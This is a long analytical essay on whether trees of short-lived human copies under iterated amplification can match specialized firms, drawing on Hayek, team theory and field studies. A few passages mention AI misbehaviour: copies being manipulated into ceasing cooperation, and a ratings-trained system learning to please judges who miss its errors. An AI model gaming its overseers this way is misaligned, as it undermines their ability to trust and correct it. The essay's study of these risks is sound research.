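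How much the loss matters depends on what f contains. Christiano isn't worried if f is only noise, because any other random bits would do as well. He is also not very worried about losing detailed information on human values, since a system could avoid disasters and stay under human control without it. The worst case is that f helps a system predict accurately or act effectively, because a system without f may then lose out to a competitor that has it.

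This kind of obstruction only affects inputs too long for a node to take in during its life. At one digit per second, a node that lives for a day can hear 86,400 digits. A tree of one-day translators wouldn't lose the ability to translate a sentence, because each could read all of it, but the tree might lose the ability to keep a character's voice consistent through a long novel.

### Giving up French

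Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent commenter on Christiano's posts, suggested translation as a realistic version of the problem. A translator learns to turn French into English by seeing many French phrases with their English equivalents. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but can't fully put into words. If the translator can only use this knowledge by reading the sentence, nobody can split the job into smaller ones without losing some of it.

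The French sentence *Il a cassé sa pipe* literally means "he has broken his pipe", but as an idiom it means "he died". If one copy translates *il a*, another *cassé* and another *sa pipe*, the tree can get the sentence wrong even if each copy translates its part correctly. A copy that looked up the whole phrase would find the idiom, but it would first have to recognize that the phrase might be one.

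Christiano would split up even a short sentence for security rather than speed, because a long enough text might contain an argument or a trick that makes a copy stop cooperating. He wants to limit each copy to questions so simple that people can test them in advance. He estimates that ten people who each generate a question every thirty seconds could produce about two million in a year. He would feel fairly safe if each copy faced only 10⁸ possible questions, and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. Ten words from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can form 10³⁰ different strings. Most are nonsense, but testers still couldn't try every sentence that a translator might meet.

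Christiano proposes to keep splitting tasks and accept that translations get worse as the pieces get smaller. Eventually the copies know no French at all and can at best recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", a version of the person who can answer only the billion most common questions.

Christiano argues that the lost skills may not matter if the impoverished overseer is still universal, meaning that enough copies of it could reach any level of ability. He makes an exception for problems that require knowledge the copies lack, including some that an ordinary person could solve. The system would have to learn French again from dictionaries, example translations and French speakers, then store it in the trained model, X. As a test, he proposes asking whether a person who had never trained for a task would still be universal. Hugh without French is still a capable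 person, and people who know no French can learn it.

People learn French over years, with one brain that hears whole sentences, but the impoverished overseer has to learn it with copies that each see only a fragment. Christiano gives no proof that this would work. He considers finding a small core of reasoning that is enough for everything else an important open problem. If amplification does work well, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50 percent chance that it will use a messy one learned from humans.

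This defense also concedes much of the objection from specialization, because it accepts that splitting work among copies can destroy expertise and relies on the system recovering it in some other way. A human firm would seem badly organized if it lost its translators' skills whenever it divided up a project.

### The business owner and the lawyer

A discussion between AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and John Wentworth helped clarify how much a tree has to achieve. Suppose a business owner needs a contract but doesn't know enough law to write a good one. Shah suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year would do as well as one who was already an expert. That much study is impractical, but he described it as one of the hopes behind iterated amplification.

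Wentworth objected that amplification adds people but doesn't give any one person more time. Shah agreed that he had been speaking loosely. He said the hope is that perhaps 2^100 copies of the business owner (more than a million trillion trillion) could draft a contract as well as an expert. Wentworth asked why anyone would expect HCH to bring the same benefits as one person thinking for a long time.

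Another participant illustrated the intuition with buying a house. With enough time, a buyer could visit every neighborhood in every suitable city and compare their safety, prices and walkability. Clones could do the same by each examining one feature of one neighborhood. With 300 cities, 30 neighborhoods per city and 30 features to check, that takes 270,000 clones. Other clones then combine the reports into a judgment of each neighborhood, and compare neighborhoods in pairs until one is left.

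House hunting suits a tree unusually well because the copies already know what the buyer likes, have nothing difficult to learn, and can report in a few words. Writing a contract, by contrast, requires knowing what tends to go wrong. Some copies of the owner could each look up the law on one clause, while others read every sentence as a hostile opponent would. They might be more thorough than a busy lawyer. But the lawyer may recognize an ordinary-looking phrase that cost their last three clients a lot of money, while the copies may have no reason to look twice at it.

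Shah's final version of the requirement is that a large team of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert. He said the idea that a tree is like one person thinking for a long time was mostly a way to make this plausible. Wentworth thought the new version made more sense and compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy in which nobody thinks for long.

Matching an expert's work is a weaker requirement than reproducing the expert. The tree of owners only has to produce a contract that holds up as well as a lawyer's, even if nothing in the tree resembles the lawyer's mind. The claim is also easier to test this way, because judges can compare two contracts without knowing how they were written.

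### Handing over unfinished work

Even if the copies can learn what they need, they still have to pass it on. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one participant asked another whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist thinking for a year. The other answered that they probably could, because each might need only a day or two to catch up, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they worked as human transistors. The ten-minute scientists have more than 40,000 times as much total working time, so the doubt is about how little time each one has.

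A simple model shows why the length of a life matters. Suppose each node lives for T hours and starts by reading notes on everything its predecessors did. Each hour of work adds notes that take h hours to read. If the chain has done W hours of work so far, the next node spends hW hours reading and has T − hW hours left. Progress stops when reading takes up the node's whole life, which happens at

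W = T/h

With an eight-hour life and six minutes of reading for each hour of work, h is 0.1 and the limit is 80 hours of useful work, however long the chain is. The first node works for eight hours, the second for 7.2, the tenth for about three, and the fiftieth for less than three minutes.

The table shows this limit for different lifetimes, and how short the notes must be for the chain to do 2,000 hours of work, a full working year.

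| Life of each node | Limit with 6 minutes of reading per hour of work | Reading per hour of work must stay below this to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 0.45 seconds |
| 8 hours | 80 hours | 14 seconds |
| 40 hours | 400 hours | 72 seconds |
| 160 hours | 1,600 hours | 4.8 minutes |

The model's assumption that notes only get longer is too pessimistic. People also rewrite them. For example, a calculus textbook lets students learn in months what took mathematicians generations to develop. If the nodes keep shortening the notes so that reading them never takes more than half of an eight-hour life, every node has at least four hours left to work and the chain can continue indefinitely. This works as long as nobody later needs what the nodes cut.

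A tree can do better than a chain, because no single copy has to read everything. Suppose a copy can read four hours of notes and write a summary one tenth as long. Ten copies can summarize 40 hours of notes, and their parent can read all ten summaries in four hours. Another layer extends this to 400 hours, and a third to 4,000, which takes 1,110 copies below the one at the top. Often the parent doesn't need summaries and can just ask a specific question, such as whether any experiment failed above a certain temperature.

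This fails when several details matter only in combination. A patient's 1,000-page medical record, for example, might mention a rash on one page, painful joints on another and a kidney problem on a third. The copies reading those pages may each leave out their detail as unimportant, and then the copy at the top never sees the pattern. The tree could assign a copy to every set of three pages, but that would take about 166 million copies. Covering every set of ten pages would take about 2.6 × 10²³.

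A doctor avoids this by thinking of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can affect the skin, joints and kidneys, and then looking for each sign. Copies can do the same if one of them thinks of lupus, perhaps while going through a list of diseases. So a tree can often handle scattered evidence when someone has already written down the pattern. It has much more trouble with a pattern nobody has described. A random function is the extreme case, because every digit matters and no description is shorter than the full table.

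Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about what they called "wide" state. Someone working on a hard problem keeps track of where they are, what they have already tried and which directions looked promising. In some methods, such as the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to certain planning problems, all of this fits into a small table, so one agent could do a step and pass the table to the next. The commenter thought creative work in science and engineering was different, because a scientist might spend a whole week digesting the notes and then vanish before adding anything.

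Christiano answered that many agents could hold the state collectively, though he called it an open question whether this works. A branch of the tree that needs another branch's findings can run that branch again. If each branch reruns every earlier branch, and those do the same, the twentieth branch sets off 524,288 runs. Christiano doesn't mind this growth, because training never runs the whole tree. He asked for examples of understanding in modern science that many short-lived people could not hold collectively. The patient with lupus isn't quite an example, since medical books describe the disease. A better one might be a scientist's sense of which of twenty anomalies is worth a year of work.

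### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to use specialists instead of generalists. A node could be a metallurgist instead of Hugh, or a team that includes a metallurgist, a lawyer and a programmer. The tree would then have a firm's skills from the start, at least wherever an expert sees enough of the problem to apply their skills.

A team of fifty puts fifty times as much labor into each training example as Hugh would alone. Sending each question only to the relevant expert would save time on each example, but X would then need enough examples from every profession. The team members also have to be trustworthy, and Yudkowsky thinks finding even a hundred people who are trustworthy enough is a huge demand. Above all, using a team of experts concedes much of the objection. A tree of experts resembles a firm much more closely than a tree of generalist copies does, so firms are better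 evidence that it would work, but its success wouldn't show that generalist copies can become experts. Using experts also doesn't help with subjects that have no experts yet.

Giving each node a longer life helps with almost every problem in this section. A copy that lives for a month can learn some calculus, read a long contract, and work for longer before the notes overwhelm its successors. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Rafael Harth treats HCH as a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and time limit, and says it is unclear whether any person would be good enough with an hour. But longer lives mean fewer training examples, and they give a copy more time to read something that manipulates it, a risk Christiano wanted to avoid by keeping questions small. If the time limit must be several years, the nodes are people who have trained for a profession.

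Strong HCH offers a way around the time limit by letting copies share an external memory and return to earlier copies. Ought, a research organization that studied whether people can solve problems by breaking them down, describes how this could work in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. When a person sends a message to a copy, the reply includes a pointer to the copy's new state. The person can send follow-up questions to any saved state as often as they like and pass the pointers to others.

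This would allow some specialization inside the tree. One copy could spend seven hours of its day learning about derivatives. The tree could then save that copy's state and restart it a thousand times, with an hour left each time, to answer a thousand different questions. But if each copy may live for only one day in total, as in Yudkowsky's example, none of these specialists has more than a day of training. If the saved state can keep growing without limit, the copy effectively has a longer life.

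Pointers are also hard to use in training. One problem Ought lists is that humans are not functional data structures, which keep their old version available after someone makes a changed one. Nobody can return a real person to how they were at three o'clock and ask them something else. A new person could read the transcript instead, but that brings back the work of catching up. Shared memory also brings back Yudkowsky's worry about copies operating something they don't understand.

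The last repair is to use distillation between rounds to build up skill in X. X can read a whole sentence at once, and after training on thousands of cases it may develop something like a practiced translator's intuition. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the process as two steps forward and one step back, because the new X should be stronger than the old one but weaker than the group it learned from. Whether ability grows depends on the size of the backward step. If amplification raises ability by 20 percent and distillation then lowers it by 10 percent, ability grows by 8 percent per round and more than doubles in ten rounds. If distillation lowers it by 20 percent, ability falls by 4 percent per round.

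Besides imitating, X can try out answers and learn from the group's ratings, so the group has to recognize a good translation but doesn't have to produce one. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano guesses that a version trained on ratings could probably be as capable as the learning method behind it, while a version trained to predict what people say probably couldn't. Training on ratings helps with skills that are easier to judge than to perform, such as Ramanujan's skill at finding theorems. It is less safe than imitation, because the system may learn to please judges who miss its mistakes. It also doesn't help much when only an expert can tell good work from bad.

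The FAQ suggests starting with a question-answering system that has learned from all of Wikipedia. Such a system would already know a great deal about metallurgy and law, so the tree wouldn't have to rediscover them. But that knowledge came from centuries of work by specialists, and the tree would still lack whatever they never wrote down.

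## Local knowledge: Hayek's argument applied to a tree

Much of the unwritten knowledge in a firm is fact rather than skill. A purchasing clerk knows that one supplier delivers late every August, and a foreman knows that the second press has run hot since Tuesday. No profession teaches these facts, so a tree of copies can't learn them by studying more metallurgy or law. Hayek (1945) made the best-known argument for their importance in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Writing in a debate about whether a government could plan a whole economy, he argued that a central board could never have the facts it would need.

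### The knowledge Hayek meant

Some economists treated planning as a calculation of the best use of all available resources, given everyone's preferences. Hayek agreed that this calculation has a solution, but objected that nobody ever has all the facts it requires. The facts are scattered among different people, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other.

Hayek says that a group of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, by which he means knowledge of general rules. But almost everyone has some local knowledge that nobody else has. One person knows of a machine that stands idle for part of the day, and another knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper can make a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. People also spend much of their working lives learning particular jobs after their training.

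This knowledge matters because circumstances keep changing. If they didn't, a planner could draw up one plan and leave it alone. Hayek observes that production continues only because people adjust it every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. He adds that firms with the same equipment can have very different costs, depending on how hard their managers work to keep costs down.

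Hayek argues that the "man on the spot" should make the decision, rather than a center that everyone reports to. His reason is that statistical reports have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. For example, a report that a region has 400 tons of tin may leave out that 50 of them are stuck behind a broken crane.

### Tin and its price

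The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek thinks he can learn enough from prices. Suppose tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a mine has closed. The price rises, and people who use tin start using less, without needing to know why it is scarce. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the adjustment spreads to people who don't know what caused it.

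Suppose the price of tin rises from $30 to $36 a kilogram (the numbers are invented). A can maker to whom a kilogram is worth $33 stops buying, while a solder maker to whom it is worth $50 continues. The tin goes where it is worth more, although neither maker knows the other exists.

Hayek adds that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach numbers like prices to its resources, because it couldn't rethink the whole plan after every small change. This applies to a tree of Hughs because the tree is about as close to a single mind as a group can get. Hayek also considers it an advantage that people can use prices without understanding what lies behind them, while Yudkowsky worries about the same lack of understanding in a tree.

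### Three obstacles for a tree

A fact can fail to reach the person who makes the decision for at least three reasons:

1. Nobody has written it down.
2. It changes faster than reports travel.
3. The person who knows it doesn't realize that it matters.

Unless Hugh happens to know a local fact himself, his copies can learn it only from the text and data they receive.

Suppose a tree has to choose a port for a cargo of machine parts. The copies can study every published timetable, but none of them shows that one harbor master always clears fruit first, and adding a million copies wouldn't change that. In a firm, someone would call a friend at the harbor. If the designers allow it, a tree can make calls too, and it has plenty of copies to make them, but too few people can answer. If each employee knows 1,000 small facts and needs a minute to explain each one, the interviews take about 17 hours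 per employee. That is manageable once, but if the facts go out of date every week, the interviews take up more than two fifths of a 40-hour week.

Delay matters most for facts like the shipper's half-empty hold. Suppose each layer of a tree needs ten minutes to read the answers from below and reply, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody else books the space in any ten minutes. The space is still free 59 percent of the time after a report has passed through five layers, but only 12 percent of the time after twenty. This delay is a serious obstacle for human organizations, but faster machines reduce it. The distilled model, X, can answer in seconds, so most of the delay comes from collecting the facts.

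The hardest case is a fact whose holder doesn't know its value. A factory might keep losing solvent while a night cleaner notices that the floor by one tank is damp every morning. The engineers have no reason to ask about the floor, and the cleaner doesn't know that solvent is missing. Copies of Hugh have the engineers' problem, because they can only ask about what occurs to them. In a firm, the cleaner might at least mention the damp floor to an engineer over lunch.

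Prices can sometimes bring out such facts. If a mine closes and the price of tin rises, someone with a shed full of old tin has reason enough to sell without knowing about the mine. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) emphasizes this part of Hayek's argument, that markets can discover or even produce relevant information as well as process what already exists. But this only works for things people trade, which excludes facts such as a damp floor.

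### Giving the policy its data

Christiano has replied that amplification is meant to produce a good policy for turning data into behavior, and that people can then give the policy the data. It was never supposed to contain facts about the world that it hadn't gathered. A rule such as "switch to aluminum when tin costs more than $35" doesn't contain today's price of tin, but it works as long as someone supplies the price. A good policy could also include instructions for finding things out.

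This is a good answer to the complaint that copies start without local knowledge, since a newly hired manager doesn't know about the hot press either. Whether it is enough depends on how well the data can replace the person on the spot.

The tree can use an unwritten fact if someone can record it. A temperature sensor on the press, for example, would replace the foreman's knowledge of how hot it is. Some knowledge is harder to record. A mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong is closer to a skill that stays in one person's brain than to a fact.

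For facts that change quickly, the reply is stronger than it first appears, because Hayek's argument does not require the man on the spot to be human. A shipping company could run a copy of X at each of 300 docks and let it act on that dock's records. The copies would start out identical, but after a year each would be working from a history that no other dock had. However, the tree would then lose part of what made it distinctive, because each copy would have lasting local knowledge, much like an experienced employee, and would no longer be a short-lived generalist.

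The reply is weakest for facts that nobody recognizes as important, because people have to know what data the policy needs before they can supply it. Hayek made a similar complaint about the economist Joseph Schumpeter, writing that to suppose one mind has all the facts is "to assume the problem away". The designers could record everything and let X search for patterns, and X might well connect the solvent to the floor. But if each copy sees only small questions, as Christiano wants for security, one copy may read about the floor and another about the solvent, and neither may find anything worth reporting.

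When work depends on local facts, a firm's success is evidence about how well a tree of copies would do only if the tree gets comparable data. A firm pays its employees partly to be in 300 places and notice things, and adding copies to a tree doesn't replace that.

### Do copies with one goal need prices?

Even with the right data, the copies have to coordinate. Human organizations coordinate badly in many ways, and Wei Dai and John Wentworth disagreed about whether copies would have the same problems.

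Wei Dai, who had studied economic theories of why firms exist and where markets go wrong, said these theories all depend on people having different interests. If everyone in the models wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiencies would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. Since copies of Hugh share their values, he saw little reason to expect them to inherit the failures of human bureaucracies.

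Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same literature. He thought a major limit on organizations is the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a joint project succeed or fail. Prices help people make good production decisions, and he argued that even people who shared a single goal would need that help. As evidence, he cited his time at startups of about 20 people, where his colleagues seemed to be on the same side but still had plenty of coordination problems.

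Another participant supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates often spent hours each week negotiating rules, such as whether takeout food was safe after 20 minutes in the oven. They replaced the rules with a price of $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Anyone could do as they liked, as long as they estimated the risk and paid the house for it.

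They got the price by adding up what an infection would cost each person. If five housemates each put that cost at $200,000 (invented figures), one microcovid costs each of them 20 cents and the house $1. Someone considering a party that carries 80 microcovids then only has to decide whether it is worth $80. The participant said everyone trusted the others to report their risks honestly, and that even so the price saved a lot of negotiation.

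The example shows that honesty alone doesn't make coordination easy. It is weaker evidence about copies, because the housemates had different tastes, and with the price they didn't have to explain how much each outing meant to them. Copies of Hugh have the same tastes, but one copy doesn't know what another has found out.

Wei Dai accepted the example but pointed out that labor-intensive work isn't necessarily a problem for HCH, which in theory has unlimited free labor. He asked why shared values and free labor together wouldn't be enough.

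Economists have studied groups like this. Garicano and Prat's *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (2011) describes two lines of research on organizations. The larger one, as Wei Dai said, is about people with conflicting aims. The less developed one includes team theory, which dates from the 1950s and is about people who share a goal but have different information.

An early example, *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972), models managers as computers that an engineer programs to maximize total output. Several factories share one raw material. Each factory manager knows two numbers about local conditions, and a resource manager knows how much material there is. In the scheme that imitates a market, the resource manager sends out a price, and each factory replies with the quantity it wants. This single reply works as well as sending both numbers. The percentage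 loss compared with telling everyone everything shrinks toward zero as the number of factories grows. These results assume a quadratic formula for production, but they show that price-like messages can be useful where nobody has anything to gain by lying.

Wentworth said he knew of no mathematics showing that a system would end up using prices internally. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, prove a result close to this. Whenever people with private information find the most valuable way to divide things up, their messages must also reveal prices that support that division, even if everyone is truthful.

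Segal (2006), in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, illustrates this with one object and two agents, who each know whether it is worth 0, 1, 2 or 3 to them. They can give it to an agent who values it most with two one-word messages. Agent 1 says "low" for 0 or 1 and "high" for 2 or 3, and then agent 2 says who gets the object. Agent 2 takes it after "low" unless its own value is 0, and after "high" only if its own value is 3.

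Suppose agent 1 says "high" and agent 2 gives the object up. Anyone who followed the exchange knows that the object is worth at least 2 to agent 1 and at most 2 to agent 2. At a price of 2, agent 1 would be willing to buy and agent 2 would have no reason to outbid. An observer could infer a price of this kind from each of the other three possible exchanges too, though nobody names one or pays anything.

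Prices aren't always a short summary, however. Nisan and Segal show that if 30 items are worth different amounts in different combinations, there must in general be a price for every combination, or more than a billion prices. A person naming one price per second would need 34 years. If the information is in a branch of the tree, a billion copies could each rerun that branch and ask for one price. Wei Dai's free labor therefore helps a lot with information the copies have worked out themselves, but much less with information that only one harbor master knows.

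Copies can also mislead each other without having conflicting interests. Wentworth expects them to play down evidence against their own answers by reflex, as people do, and expects persuasive claims to travel up the tree whether or not they are true. If one answer in a thousand is persuasive nonsense, a tree with a million nodes produces a thousand such answers.

Garicano and Prat describe a model from team theory that bears on identical copies. Its workers are equally able but see the world differently. A firm does best with workers who see the world the same way when their actions have to fit together, and with a mixture when one worker's action can substitute for another's. Checking a contract for errors is mostly the second kind of work. If each reader finds a given error 60 percent of the time, two readers with unrelated blind spots find it 84 percent of the time, while two with the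 same blind spots still find it only 60 percent.

### When AI makes local knowledge portable

Hayek assumed that much local knowledge has to stay where it is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will change this. It can digitize old records, learn unwritten know-how from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that no person could list. It can also handle far more information at once than a human planner. If they are right, the data that Christiano's reply depends on should become much easier to supply.

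The model has a headquarters and two managers who each run, for example, a café. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighborhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. The parties later share the proceeds according to what each adds. A manager who owns the café has more reason to make the effort, because they could still earn something if talks with headquarters broke down.

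Let V be the value that a little more of this effort adds when the manager and headquarters work with one café. Running both cafés together multiplies that value by λ, and a manager alone could achieve a fraction α of V. Apart from a part that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for the extra effort is

- λV/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- V/6 + αV/2 if each manager owns one

The reward under central ownership is higher when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when joint control makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

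If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership becomes better, which is how Brynjolfsson and Hitzig express Hayek's conclusion in their model. Headquarters can't run a café without that knowledge, so owning the café wouldn't increase headquarters' reward for investing, and it would take away something the manager could fall back on.

They add a limit on how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. With N cafés, of which it can handle K, central ownership is better if

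λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1))

For ten cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can handle two cafés, 2.5 if it can handle five, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI that raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, therefore favors central control even if nothing else changes.

The case for local ownership in this model depends on managers needing a reward, which copies of Hugh don't. For the copies, the reasons to leave a decision local are that the knowledge can't be sent to the center or that the center can't process it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to reduce both problems.

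Their evidence that this has begun is suggestive. In the 1980s the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. All this began long before current AI, though, and a firm can grow without centralizing more of its decisions.

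Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list reasons control could stay dispersed. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in some settings, and models trained on past data can fail in rare situations. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions. No contract can cover every contingency, even one between machines. Laws may require a human to make certain decisions, and people may prefer a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

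In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move control away from the center. In a franchise, much of the unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already written down in the franchise manual. With AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognize that knowledge could flow this way, but think the gains from coordination would still favor the center where decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports conclusions about Hayek and planned economies.

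The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Uses and Limits of Local Knowledge*, accepts Hayek's case for prices but thinks Hayek put too much faith in the hunches of people on the spot. Computers overtook the best chess players, and trading programs now find price differences faster than experienced traders do. Baseball teams now rely on statistics as well as scouts. In these cases, the numbers that mattered were easy to record. It is harder to see how a computer would beat the cleaner who noticed the damp floor, unless someone had put a sensor there.

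## Field studies: how much specialization adds to human work

Researchers have measured the effects of specialization in workshops, law offices, hospitals, supermarkets and software teams, and found anything from a threefold gain to a loss. Averaging these results would make no sense, because the researchers measured different things. A surgeon who operates every day improves with practice, while a workshop owner who takes over the difficult jobs only makes better use of an existing skill. Identical copies can spread an existing skill very easily, although they can't practice.

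### Workshops where almost everyone does everything

Small furniture and metal workshops in Uganda are about as close as real firms come to a team of generalists. *Self-Employment Within the Firm* (Bassi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,115 manufacturing firms and 2,883 of their employees. Most of the firms made furniture or metal products, and the rest milled grain. Interviewers went through each person's last working day hour by hour and recorded which of 17 tasks they had done.

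The average firm had 5.7 workers, including the owner. In furniture and metalwork, about 85 percent of employees worked on each step of making a door or a window. If firms had divided up the steps as fully as possible, only 25 to 30 percent would have worked on each one. Owners specialized somewhat more. In firms with more than five workers, they spent about half their time on jobs such as buying materials and dealing with customers, although this work could have filled their whole day.

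Bassi and colleagues think the main reason is that customers want custom-made products. A worker who has measured a doorway and talked to the customer can make the door more easily than explain it to several others. Grain mills, which mostly turn maize into flour, divide up the work much more.

To estimate what the workshops lose, the researchers built a model in which people differ in ability and the ablest person, usually the owner, can take over the most complex tasks. The more the owner does this, the more each employee's output depends on the owner's ability instead of their own. The researchers estimate that owners currently pass on about 25 percent of their productivity to their workers. In the model, output would fall by 20 percent if owners passed on none of it and triple if they passed on all of it. Nobody has tested these results by making the workshops specialize.

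A tree of generalists can match a threefold gain from specialization by copying a more skilled worker. Suppose an owner working alone could make ten doors a week, and each of five employees could make four. Working separately, the six would make 30. If specialization let everyone work at the owner's level, they would make 60. Six copies of the owner, each making whole doors, would also make 60.

This gain comes from matching people to tasks, so a tree doesn't need it if Hugh is as good as the best person in the firm. For the same reason, it isn't evidence that a group can do better than its best member, which amplification requires. In the model, specialization raises everyone toward the owner's level and lets the best owners run larger firms, but it doesn't raise anyone above that level.

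The 20 percent that these firms already gain over self-employment isn't a good estimate of a tree's gain either. In a follow-up survey, only two or three employees had worked on any one item, even in firms with eight to ten workers. Employees were mostly making whole products side by side, whereas a tree has to split a problem that no single copy can solve.

### Partners, associates and fields of law

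Legal work is closer to the questions a tree would have to answer. Garicano and Hubbard, in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, used confidential census records in which American law offices reported how many of their lawyers specialized in each of 13 fields. They concentrated on small, isolated markets and found that lawyers in larger markets were more likely to specialize in one field. Nationally, the share of lawyers in general practice fell from 44 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 1992, and most of the drop came in the first five years.

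Lawyers specialize as soon as there are enough clients, presumably because it pays. But the records don't show whether the specialists wrote better contracts. They could have specialized just to avoid spending years learning a second field, and copies can share that training.

*The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) combined data on lawyers' earnings with a model of hierarchies and estimated that productivity in the industry rises by at least 30 percent when the most knowledgeable lawyers specialize by leaving easier problems to others. An earlier version, *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2007), called the effect "substantial but not dramatic" and explained that lawyers face diverse problems and tend to customize the solutions. Custom work seems to limit specialization in law offices as it does in Ugandan workshops.

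Since copying the expert makes such a hierarchy unnecessary, a tree of partners wouldn't lose this 30 percent, but a tree of associates would.

The estimate also leaves out the specialization that matters most for the objection. It compares offices that have a hierarchy with offices that don't, so it doesn't measure what would happen if a patent lawyer also had to handle divorces and wills. The effect of that change depends on how long expertise takes to build and how well people keep it.

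### How doctors gain and lose skill

Hospitals are a good place to study expertise because they record patient deaths. James, Lundborg and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-by-doing and productivity growth among high-skilled workers*, studied doctors in Sweden who treated heart attacks. The doctors kept improving with experience for a long time, and recent experience helped more than older experience. Their productivity grew as fast as their wages over the first four years of their careers and then leveled off. That fits Babbage's guess that narrow practice helps mostly in the first three or four years.

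A node can't build up years of experience, so a tree would have this skill only if Hugh already had it or distillation built it up in X.

Skill also fades without practice. Hockenberry and Helmchen, in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, examined 56,315 heart bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. Each additional day a surgeon had spent away from the operating room raised a patient's risk of dying in the hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points (2.4 percent in relative terms), or about seven more deaths per 10,000 patients.

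A person who works in ten fields will be out of practice in most of them at any given time, which is a good reason for people to specialize. Copies can avoid this problem, because designers could save a doctor at the end of a busy month and start every copy in that condition, even years later. But if Hugh had to learn many trades before being copied, his skills in the first few would fade before he finished the last.

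Doctors also benefit from knowing the people they work with. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65. For two heart procedures, Chen measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient in the hospital. When their shared experience was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between teams), patients were 10 to 14 percent less likely to die within 30 days. If 50 out of 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means five to seven fewer deaths. The patients also needed fewer medical resources.

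Copies of Hugh may start with much of this familiarity, since each knows what Hugh means by "probably fine" and which steps he tends to skip when he is tired. During training, though, the person works with X, an imitation of the whole group that changes after every round. The person would have to keep relearning what X is good at, a bit like a surgeon whose colleagues are replaced every month.

### Cashiers, programmers and what specialists don't learn

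Some gains from specialization don't depend on lasting skill. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes an experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and collect the payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer over payments, as if effort on one task left less for the other. In the experiment, cashiers rotated between the usual job and one in which they only scanned. Their scanning productivity rose by more than 10 percent when they only scanned, and neither practice nor differences among customers explained the increase.

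A node also does only one thing, so it should be able to get this kind of gain. But automating the payments let the cashiers specialize without any extra work to coordinate. When a node answers part of a question, another node still has to read the answer and fit it into the whole.

In less routine work, specialization may lower output. Liu (2025), in *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, studied 64,400 software teams on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Liu sorted about 35 million files into ten kinds of task, such as server management and interface design, then scored each team from 0, where members shared every kind of task equally, to 1, where they divided the tasks as fully as possible.

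When teams were one standard deviation more specialized, they wrote 24 percent fewer lines of code, and 2 percent fewer users marked their project as a favorite each month. They also took about a day longer to resolve problems that users reported. Their code was slightly more likely to pass review, perhaps because it was better or because nobody else on the team knew enough to object.

Managers may change how they divide work when a project is in trouble, so Liu also studied a GitHub feature that automatically spreads code reviews and reported problems across a team. Liu compared 3,864 teams that adopted the feature with similar teams that didn't. The adopters became less specialized. Their output in lines of code rose by 21 percent, its quality, as measured by users' favorites, rose by 4 percent, and their members communicated 13 percent more.

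These figures come from a preliminary draft and probably make the effect look clearer than it is. Liu counts people as working on a file if they write it, review it or comment on it, so a team that assigns reviews more evenly will look less specialized even if everyone keeps writing the same kind of code. Lines of code are also a crude measure of output. Finally, teams chose when to adopt the feature, and some may have adopted it because they expected to get busier.

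Even so, the study weakens the claim that specialization is the main source of every firm's strength. Liu thinks the generalists in these teams do well because they learn from one another's tasks, so that someone who reviewed the server code in March can fix a related problem in June. Short-lived copies in a tree can't easily imitate this, because the copy that reviewed the code would be gone by June.

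People also learn a good deal from colleagues in other kinds of work. *Learning from Coworkers*, a study of German employment records, estimates that 4 to 9 percent of workers' total compensation takes the form of learning from coworkers, especially those who know more. Specialization could reduce this learning if colleagues had less work in common, but it could also give them more to teach each other.

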